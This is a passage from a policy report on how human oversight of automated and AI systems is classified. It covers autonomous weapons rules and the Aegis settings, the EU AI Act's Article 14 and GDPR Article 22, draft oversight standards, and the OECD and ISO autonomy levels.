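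The classes also don't depend on how the operator arrived at the choice. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) discusses Lavender and The Gospel, software that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify people and sites in Gaza as possible targets. Both recommend targets but do not fire, so they are not autonomous weapons. But one officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender named. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine each target independently. If the officer's account is right, a weapon used on his approval would still be classed as semi-autonomous, even though little human judgment went into choosing the target.

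How much scrutiny a weapon gets inside the Pentagon depends on its class. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the Deputy Secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 edition extended the exemption to supervised systems that protect unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. The revision otherwise changed little. For example, it dropped "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it defines an operator as a person.

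### Why "appropriate levels" is not a class

Designers of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must make sure that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This phrase sets a standard of conduct rather than a category of weapon, and what satisfies it depends on the circumstances. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

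A commander can exercise judgment without controlling a weapon by hand, by deciding where, when and why to use it and checking that the use is lawful. The directive also sets duties that an inspector could verify. Testers must check, in realistic conditions and against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, that it finishes an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or, if it can't, that it stops the attack or requests operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. But the directive sets no minimum for the judgment itself, such as a number of seconds or an act that a person must always perform.

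### One ship in several classes

Aegis, the radar and missile system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, shows how class and standard come apart. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotated its successor. His book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings for Aegis, which fit the directive's classes roughly as follows:

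| Setting | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The crew directs each engagement | Semi-autonomous |
| Semi-Auto | The system works out how to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Auto SM | The system does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before it fires | Semi-autonomous |
| Auto-Special | The system fires at any threat that fits criteria the crew has set, unless the crew stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous |

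The ship has the same radar, missiles and crew in every row, and a sailor can change its class in moments. Calling Aegis "an autonomous weapon" is therefore as imprecise as calling a car "level 4". An official reviewing the design has to plan for the most autonomous setting, because the definition covers what a weapon *can* do, but an accident investigator needs to know which setting was on.

To judge whether the crew exercised appropriate judgment, the investigator needs to know the circumstances as well as the setting. A missile that flies just below the speed of sound and comes into view 25 kilometres away arrives in less than a minute and a half. If a dozen of these missiles attack a ship in open ocean, Auto-Special may be the only setting that can save it, and the crew has exercised its judgment in advance by writing narrow criteria. Using the same setting under a busy airline route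 could be reckless.

Human authorisation does not guarantee that a target has been correctly identified. In July 1988 the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, authorised the missile launch that destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. His crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter, and some reported that it was descending while the ship's data showed it climbing.

### Changes since 2023

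President Trump ordered a new edition of the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update, and it requires a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so this section describes the classes in the January 2023 edition.

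The memorandum does not prescribe new classes. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions. Gallego (2026), a US senator, sent the Pentagon more practical questions, such as how it would stop an enemy from manipulating these weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, a separate document, has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision approved in April 2026 but not released to the public. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always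 in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement is consistent with Aegis in Auto-Special only if the critical decision is turning the setting on, or if the official did not count Aegis as AI.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in which an operator approves whatever appears on the screen, but the phrase did not specify what an operator has to know or do for control to be meaningful.

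The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which people control their actions if they respond to reasons and the actions are their own. Their account has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
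- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what its effects may be, and also understands that others can rightly hold that person responsible for them.

Suppose the crew of an Aegis ship turns on Auto-Special to destroy incoming missiles and spare everyone else. The system tracks the crew's reasons if it would hold fire on an airliner. If the crew's criteria can't distinguish airliners from missiles, tracking fails even if a sailor watches every shot. Tracing fails if the officer in charge never learned how the system treats an aircraft with a broken transponder, and nobody else in the chain both understood this and accepted responsibility for it.

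This account is more demanding than a rule that someone must approve each attack, because a person who presses the fire button could still lack meaningful human control. It is also more permissive, because a weapon that nobody can recall could be under such control. The account is hard to apply because an admiral, a software designer and a gunner may have conflicting reasons, and an inspector would have to decide whose reasons count and how closely the system must follow them. The two conditions work better as questions for designers than as a boundary between legal and illegal weapons.

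The US government has resisted "control" for a different reason. It argues that weapons should be assessed by whether they do what their commander intends, and that automation can help with this. For example, a guided missile can hit the intended building when an unguided bomb might hit the one next door. An operator who presses a button by reflex has control but exercises little judgment. The United Kingdom prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", which is even looser. Both formulas also suit countries that already have weapons like Aegis and want to keep them.

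### The UN talks in late 2026

In the CCW talks, the chair's working drafts of 2024 and 2025 combined the rival terms into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States objected to the word "control", while many treaty supporters wanted the word "meaningful". The group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the report set out "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted states to spend one year turning these elements into a binding protocol.

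States declined to do so at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules, although more than 100 states wanted a treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

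The experts have not settled whether people must have "control" or only "judgment", or whether to qualify the term with "meaningful", "appropriate" or nothing. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would instead prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly.

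### Whether to leave the term open

Supporters of an open term can point to Aegis. A rule strict enough for an attack on a crowded city, such as human approval of every target, could stop a ship from responding to a missile attack in time, and a rule loose enough for the ship would be useless in the city. Open standards are also normal in the law of war, which requires "feasible" precautions to protect civilians and lets commanders work out what is feasible. An open term can also outlast the technology its drafters had in mind, and it can help diplomats reach agreement, because states that would never accept one definition may all accept an ambiguous phrase.

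The main objection is that whoever uses the weapon also decides what level of human judgment is appropriate. Under the directive, Pentagon officials interpret the standard, apply it and can waive the review. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic warned that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons instead of controlling them. If a treaty used the same wording, a state accused of violating it could also nearly always reply that its level of judgment suited the context.

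This objection is persuasive for a treaty, but a stricter adjective would not answer it, because states could argue over "meaningful" just as easily. The ICRC's proposals are more promising. Besides the two bans, it has recommended limiting what kinds of target an autonomous weapon may attack, how long and over how large an area it may operate, and where it may be used, for example only where there are no civilians. An investigator could check most of these limits against a ship's logs without first deciding what human control means.

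## European Union law and its human oversight standards

The European Union (EU) AI Act requires "effective" human oversight of many civilian AI systems but does not define "effective". The term is therefore open to argument, much like "appropriate" human judgment in weapons. The EU had earlier tried an approach closer to sorting oversight into classes.

### The three models of 2019

In 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which described three ways to oversee a system:

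- *Human-in-the-loop*: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation.
- *Human-in-command*: people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

The first definition is looser than the usual one, because people only need to be *able* to intervene in each decision. It would cover a bank clerk who can stop any refusal letter before it goes out, although that clerk is on the loop in the usual sense. The second could include an engineer who helped design the system as well as the person watching it run. The third resembles "over the loop".

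Later writers tightened the definitions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, defines "in the loop" as human involvement in every decision and "on the loop" as human monitoring of overall operations. The Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, treats a process as in the loop only if it cannot finish without a conscious human act. He also thinks that human-in-command oversight should always be present, with one of the other models added where the risks call for it. On that view, the three models overlap, and a bank could use all of them for the same scoring system.

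The expert group considered it impossible or undesirable in many cases to involve a person in every decision. It proposed that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), repeats both points in its non-binding guide to human oversight under the AI Act.

The AI Act's introductory recitals cite the 2019 guidelines, but Article 14, its main provision on human oversight, uses none of the three terms. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether a credit scorer is "in the loop" or "on the loop" before applying the law. The terms still appear in advisory documents such as AESIA's guide, which has a section headed "Human in/on the loop". Laux notes that a 2022 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)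 calls for a qualified human in the loop to authorise the automated decisions of high-risk systems. The AI Act has no such general rule.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for scoring credit applicants and screening job candidates. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate obligations. The article first requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

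Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 classifies them only by who puts them in place. The provider builds some into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, a software firm might design its credit scorer to hold every refusal of a large loan until a clerk releases it. It might instead write in the instructions that the bank should have a clerk check these refusals. The law allows either kind of measure or both. The second is much cheaper for the firm but probably more expensive for the bank.

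The provider must also supply the system in a way that gives its overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". With the bank's clerk as the example, they are:

1. To understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The clerk knows, for instance, that scores are unreliable for people who have just arrived from abroad.
2. To remain aware of automation bias.
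3. To interpret the output correctly. The clerk knows whether a score of 30 means a 30 per cent chance of default or a place in the bottom third of applicants.
4. To decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. To intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

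The words "safe state" matter in the last ability because stopping a system can itself cause harm. If the clerk stops the scoring system, the main effect is a backlog of letters. AESIA's guide uses the example of a smart insulin pump whose faulty sensor leads it to propose the wrong dose, which the patient takes because no doctor has checked it. A pump that switches off could also injure the patient, so its designers have to decide what it should do once someone has interrupted it.

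The five abilities cover what a person can do, but not when the person has to do it. A clerk who signs each refusal and a clerk who watches on a screen as refusals go out could both have all five.

### When the overseer has to look first

Wojdyło nevertheless finds an implicit boundary in the fourth ability, between reversible and irreversible outputs. He considers it implausible that overseers must always be able to "reverse" an output, because this would in effect ban high-risk systems with irreversible outputs, including some that manage critical infrastructure. He proposes that when an output is irreversible, the overseer must be able to examine each case before the output takes effect and decide not to use the system. When the output is reversible, checking afterwards can be enough, and the deployer might check only contested decisions, though he also recommends testing a sample of the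 rest.

Wojdyło's example is software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and can remove anyone it suspects of cheating. A student removed by mistake loses the chance to sit the exam, so the person overseeing the software should see each proposed removal in time to prevent it. Wojdyło calls this a strict form of on-the-loop oversight, but if the software must wait for the overseer to confirm a removal, most people would say the overseer is in the loop.

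The proposal would give regulators a more useful dividing line than the loop terms because it depends on what happens to the person affected. But it is hard to decide what counts as reversible. A bank can reverse a mistaken refusal a month later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. Wojdyło also concedes that checking every case beforehand may be very difficult for systems that run infrastructure, and that his interpretation of the Act is only one possibility.

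Article 14 puts people in the loop for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium camera matches a visitor's face to a photograph of a banned fan, two members of staff must each compare the images before anyone turns the visitor away.

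The two-person requirement is the most concrete rule in the article, and an inspector could check compliance from a log. But it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception can remove the second reviewer where a mistake may do the most damage.

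### The deployer's duties

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, also counts two other tasks from the article as part of the deployer's oversight work: ensuring that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

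The requirements for "authority" and "support" address two common ways oversight fails. A junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to reverse a refusal lacks authority, and one with 30 seconds per file arguably lacks support. The Act doesn't set a minimum for either or specify which qualifications make an overseer competent.

Article 26 of the AI Act specifies whom the deployer must assign to oversight, but does not explicitly require the deployer to keep the system under oversight while using it. Wojdyło calls this an "essential defect". A bank could argue that the article only regulates oversight the bank has chosen to carry out, and could cite the wording that leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

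Wojdyło rejects that argument, mainly because of how the provisions fit together. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight, which would be odd if oversight were optional. His reading is better, since the alternative would let a bank buy a system with every oversight feature and use none of them. But his reading makes the bank's duty depend heavily on the provider's instructions, which a careless provider might leave vague.

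### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The bank's applicants also have rights under the GDPR, where human involvement plays almost the opposite role. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

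| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Significant decisions about people, made solely by automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems, including those that only make recommendations |
| What changes if a person genuinely makes the decision | The article no longer applies | The article still applies |
| Who has the main duty | The organisation that makes the decision | The provider of the system |
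| What it gives the person affected | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions | No individual right |

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a human makes the final decision, which gives organisations a reason to claim that one does. Laux describes a university that uses AI to recommend which students to admit and leaves the final decision to an employee, who may merely rubber-stamp the recommendations. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this risk in 2017, saying that human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't create the same incentive, because it requires oversight of a high-risk recommender whether or not a human makes the final decision.

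In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU made Article 22 harder to avoid. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan on the basis of her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in general terms, but it withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

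The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The Court left the German court to decide whether a national law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

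The ruling depends on whether the loan refusal or the credit score counts as the decision. The clerk who signs the refusal letter is in the loop for the refusal, but nobody is in the loop for the score, which largely settles the outcome. The Court treated the score as the decision, so a later signature doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22. A lender that wants to rely on human judgment would need clerks who sometimes depart from the score for their own reasons.

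The Court did not quantify "draws strongly", so it is unclear whether a lender that follows the score in 80 per cent of cases meets that description. The judgment also concerned a score that one company sends to another, so its application to a bank that calculates scores itself is less clear. Even so, the judgment comes closer than the text of Article 14 to a test of how people behave, because a court can compare the scores with the lender's decisions.

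### The delay

Article 22 has applied since 2018, but Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The EU originally planned to apply most of the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. There are now two dates:

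- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The amendment also removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI system is supposed to brake when a person steps in front of it. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the EU's separate law on machinery. Until it does, the forklift's maker has no AI-specific duty to design that system for human oversight.

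One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### How a standard could make Article 14 testable

A harmonised standard turns a general legal duty into specific requirements that engineers can apply. The Commission asks two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write it. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. If the Commission then cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that conform to it gain a legal presumption of conformity with the parts of the AI Act it covers, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. A provider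 may comply in another way but must then show that its oversight measures are adequate.

One requirement is that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A provider could claim to have met it by displaying "Remember to check the score" above every file. A standard could instead require the provider to give trained clerks 200 files, including 20 with scores that the testers know to be wrong, and count how many of the wrong scores the clerks catch. It could also set a minimum number. These figures are invented, but a test of this kind would let two auditors of the same system reach the same answer.

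By late 2026 the Commission had cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system Article 17 requires of providers, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14, which covers human oversight.

### The draft European standard on human oversight

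The draft European standard intended for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. JTC 21 first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA's guide still listed that document in December 2025. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists three separate parts, with human oversight as the third. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

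The table of contents is free to read in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body. The draft has 29 or so pages, and its headings follow Article 14 closely:

| Article 14 | Matching headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Continuous monitoring measures; alert-triggered intervention measures |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
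| Interpret the output | Output interpretation support; training material |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | One heading for each of the three |
| Stop the system safely | Safe state transition |
| Two-person check for remote biometric identification | Prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; independence and competency of reviewers |

The matches in the table are based on the wording of the headings. The draft's own table of correspondence with the AI Act is in an annex that the free contents list does not reproduce.

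Unlike Article 14, the draft also divides oversight measures into classes: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A clerk would carry out retrospective review by rereading last month's refusals, alert-triggered intervention by responding to a warning about a suspicious batch, and continuous monitoring by watching the screen all day. This gives retrospective review a clear place, which it lacks in the three-part loop scheme. Because the classes apply to measures rather than systems, a bank could use all three at once without making the label ambiguous.

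None of the three category headings mentions approval before an output takes effect, which is what "in the loop" ordinarily means. The heading on unreviewed identification outputs suggests that the draft requires approval for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the draft may cover approval under another heading, such as the one on overriding outputs. If it doesn't, the EU's most detailed scheme for human oversight will have no general category for such approval.

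Several other headings cover problems that the law leaves open. One covers the "reaction timeframe", presumably how quickly a person has to respond to prevent harm. Another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it might be for software that balances a power grid in milliseconds. A third covers overload and conflict, and a fourth covers "limitations on residual risk" where the deployer carries out the measures. These limitations may restrict how much risk a provider can leave for its customers to manage, but the heading doesn't show how strict they are.

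The most important details are in the text that DIN sells from €105.20. The contents list does not give the definitions, the conditions for choosing one kind of measure over another, the method of the automation bias test or any pass mark. Both headings on automation bias begin on the same page as the next topic, so the test can't be described at much length. BSI, the British standards body, offered another way to read the draft through its comment page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which lists four comments.

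The public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result, and two weeks later Parliament's research service still described every standard except the one on quality management as under development. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in JTC 21, expects the remaining standards by early 2027 (*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written*, 2026). That would give providers of credit-scoring systems less than a year to use the human oversight standard before December 2027, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite it.

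It is also uncertain whether the comments will change the first edition. To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets them skip the formal vote that normally follows a positive enquiry vote and hold the comments for the next version. Their announcement does not name prEN 18229-3. If they apply the measure to it, a comment made in September that the automation bias test is too easy might not be addressed until the second edition, while providers already benefit from the first.

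### The international standards

ISO and the IEC are working on the same subject for worldwide use. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with controllability, the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how an AI system functions. It describes how a controller observes the system's state, changes that state, and takes or hands back control, as when a driver takes over from a level 3 car. It also covers the resources each transfer requires and how to handle uncertainty during a transfer.

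A system can be controllable without being under human oversight. A bank's scoring system with a working stop button is controllable even if the bank has nobody to press it. The controller can also be another machine, whereas Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, extends the work on controllability to the people who are supposed to exercise that control.

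The enquiry on the draft of ISO/IEC 42105 ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists the same draft, dated 24 November 2025. It is unclear whether ISO has since published the final standard. The free listings do not describe the standard's classes or recommendations, and the German edition of the draft costs at least €74.40.

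The title of ISO/IEC 42105 calls it guidance, which means it makes recommendations and doesn't set requirements. An auditor therefore could not fail a company for ignoring it. It also would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it. A bank in Brazil or Japan may find it a useful source of common terms, but a provider selling in the EU has more reason to buy the European draft.

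### Whether "effective" is too vague

Laux criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for requiring effective oversight with little indication of what would make it effective. The proposal required overseers to be competent but didn't specify which qualifications they needed or how far they could rely on other AI tools. Article 26 of the final Act requires that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, which answers part of the criticism. The rest still stands, because an overseer can have all five abilities in Article 14 and still miss most of the system's mistakes. Human reviewers' performance in experiments makes this a realistic worry.

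The vagueness also favours providers. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. It chooses the oversight measures, decides whether they are effective and declares that the system complies. A regulator can challenge the declaration later but would have to argue over what "effective" means, because the Act doesn't define it.

Writing a loop class into the law would have been worse. If the Act had required a human in the loop for every high-risk system, a clerk could have complied by signing each refusal without reading it, and software that has to act in milliseconds would have been ruled out. A functional rule, which specifies what people must be able to do, can cover both a credit scorer and an insulin pump without prescribing the same job for a clerk and a doctor. Laux himself accepts that a law covering so many sectors may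 not have been able to say much more while there were no standards for effective oversight.

Giving humans more power over a system does not always make it safer. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let an automated flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others always let the pilot override the system. The European Parliament wanted Article 14 to discourage human interference that would increase risks or make the system perform worse, but the final text leaves this out. An engineer who wants to limit the overseer's power on safety grounds therefore has to rely on the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

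A good standard could give "effective" a meaning that auditors can test while keeping the law general. But a committee would then settle questions the legislature left open, such as how many missed errors are acceptable when a missed error means someone is denied a loan. WITNESS reports that these committees consist overwhelmingly of company representatives, because few public-interest groups can spare the time. The European Ombudsman noted in an inquiry that the Commission has refused to share JTC 21's minutes with the general public, citing copyright and personal data. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

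In 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission should have disclosed four of them, mostly on toy safety, to two organisations that had asked for copies. That reasoning should also cover an AI standard once the Commission has cited it, but it does not clearly cover drafts, which outsiders could still change.

The case for Article 14 as it stands therefore depends on a draft standard that few people outside the committees have read. If the final standard sets a pass mark for automation bias, a regulator will be able to show that a particular system's oversight is ineffective. If it only requires providers to run a test and file the result, they will continue to decide what counts as "effective", as long as they can defend their definition.

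## OECD and ISO autonomy levels, and what surveys and incident records do with them

The OECD's (2022) framework ranks AI systems by autonomy, which the EU AI Act does not do. The framework describes a system on five dimensions: the people it affects, its economic context, its data, its model, and its task and output. Autonomy comes under task and output. In the terms of Mökander and colleagues, the five dimensions form a Matrix, and the autonomy levels form a small Ladder within it.

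### The OECD's four levels

The OECD bases a system's autonomy level on how much say a person has between the system's output and an action in the world. Either a person or a machine may carry out that action.

| OECD level | Loop term | Definition | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy | Human support | The system cannot act on its output, which the human uses or disregards "at will" | A clerk reads a credit score and decides |
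| Low-action autonomy | Human-in-the-loop | The system acts on its output "if the human agrees" | The system sends a refusal once a clerk approves it |
| Medium-action autonomy | Human-on-the-loop | The system acts on its output "unless the human vetoes" | The system sends a refusal after an hour unless a clerk stops it |
| High-action autonomy | Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts on its output "without human involvement" | The system sends every refusal immediately |

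The OECD credits the levels to Mica Endsley's 1987 work on aviation. They closely match the top four of the five levels that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. The OECD leaves out the lowest level, "no automation", which has little use in a framework for AI systems.

The first two rows of the table both count as "in the loop" in the usual sense, but the OECD uses the term only for the second. The distinction is useful because a clerk who only has to click "approve" can let a bad refusal through more easily than one who has to make the decision and write the letter.

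The levels cover only carrying out the action, the last of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues rated. A system's level doesn't depend on how much it contributes to the analysis or the choice. SCHUFA's scoring system, for example, would have no action autonomy, because it could not itself refuse anyone a loan. A regulator who used the OECD level to decide which systems need attention could therefore overlook one that largely determines the outcome.

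### One credit scorer, three possible levels

The OECD's network of experts applied the framework to four systems. They rated the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero as high autonomy, a system that helps run a factory as medium, and both a credit scorer and a creative-writing tool built on GPT-3, an early language model, as low. But in slides presenting the framework, the OECD (2022) gave credit scoring as an example of medium autonomy, with a human on the loop.

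There is also a good case for classifying the credit scorer as having no autonomy, because the OECD describes it as a recommendation engine that helps a bank employee judge an applicant, which sounds like human support. The same case applies to the writing tool if the writer is free to use or discard each paragraph.

Three banks could buy the same credit-scoring software and use it at three different autonomy levels. One may show the score to a clerk, another may ask the clerk to approve a refusal, and a third may send refusals unless the clerk objects. The OECD concluded that its framework suits specific applications better than generic systems, but even "a credit-scoring system" is too generic to have a single autonomy level.

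People outside the network had similar trouble. In June 2021 the OECD invited the public to classify seven systems in an online survey, and 151 people completed it. On average, 56 per cent of respondents agreed on a system's autonomy and 58 per cent on the degree of human involvement, but 70 per cent agreed on whether a system posed risks to human rights, a question that also had three possible answers. Of the 26 people who classified the credit scorer, no more than half chose the same answer on autonomy. Respondents agreed strongly only on AlphaGo Zero, presumably because it clearly makes its moves without a person's approval.

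These results resemble those of Aiken, whose participants also agreed more on impact than on autonomy. But the survey doesn't show how well the final wording works, because it asked about the autonomy levels and the loop terms separately, as a presentation by the OECD (2021) had listed them. The published framework pairs them, so "low autonomy" and "human-in-the-loop" are now two names for one level.

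### The table in ISO/IEC 22989

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, also from 2022, defines basic AI terms and includes a table of automation levels. (It is separate from ISO/IEC 42105, the guidance on human oversight.) Levels 0 to 5 have nearly the same names as SAE's levels of driving automation, and the standard adds a level 6. The approximate comparison in the last column below is not part of the standard.

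| ISO/IEC level | What the system does | Nearest OECD level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Nothing by itself; the operator has full control | None |
| 1: Assistance | Assists an operator | No-action or low |
| 2: Partial automation | Fully automates some sub-functions, while an external agent stays in control | Any, depending on the sub-function |
| 3: Conditional automation | Performs a specific job continuously, while an external agent stands ready to take over | Medium or high |
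| 4: High automation | Performs parts of its mission without external intervention | High for those parts |
| 5: Full automation | Can perform its entire mission without external intervention | High, unless the deployer adds an approval or a veto |
| 6: Autonomy | Can change its goals or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight | High |

ISO/IEC 22989 mainly ranks how much of the job a system can do without outside help, while the OECD ranks how much say a person has over each action. Suppose one lending program checks an applicant's documents, calculates a score and drafts the letter, but can't send the letter until a clerk approves it. A second program corrects misspelled addresses by itself, but a clerk directs everything else it does. The first program is probably level 4 on the ISO/IEC table and the second level 2. But the OECD would give the first program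 low autonomy, because a clerk has to approve the letter, and could give the second high autonomy, because nobody approves its corrections.

The scales also differ on who or what can supervise. The "external agent" in the ISO/IEC table can be another machine, so the credit scorer could be at level 3 if a second program monitors it and takes over when it malfunctions. On the OECD's scale, the scorer would have high autonomy because no human is involved.

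The OECD and ISO/IEC 22989 define autonomy differently. A system that sends refusals with nobody watching has high autonomy under the OECD's definition, but ISO/IEC 22989 classes it as automated. The standard reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or domain of use, and calls everything below that "heteronomous", or subject to outside control. A vendor's claim to sell an "autonomous credit scorer" could therefore be correct under the OECD's definition but not under ISO's.

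Organisations continue to create new scales alongside these two. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US research centre, cites both SAE's J3016 and ISO/IEC 22989 in its scale for work shared between humans and machines. Its levels include a human as the primary worker, a machine as the primary worker, a human as supervisor, and a machine working alone.

### What AI vendors sell to banks

The OECD's four levels have had at least one large practical use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) applies them to companies that sell AI to the financial industry. The Centre surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026, including 146 AI vendors. It sorted 143 of the vendors by the most autonomous level that their products enable:

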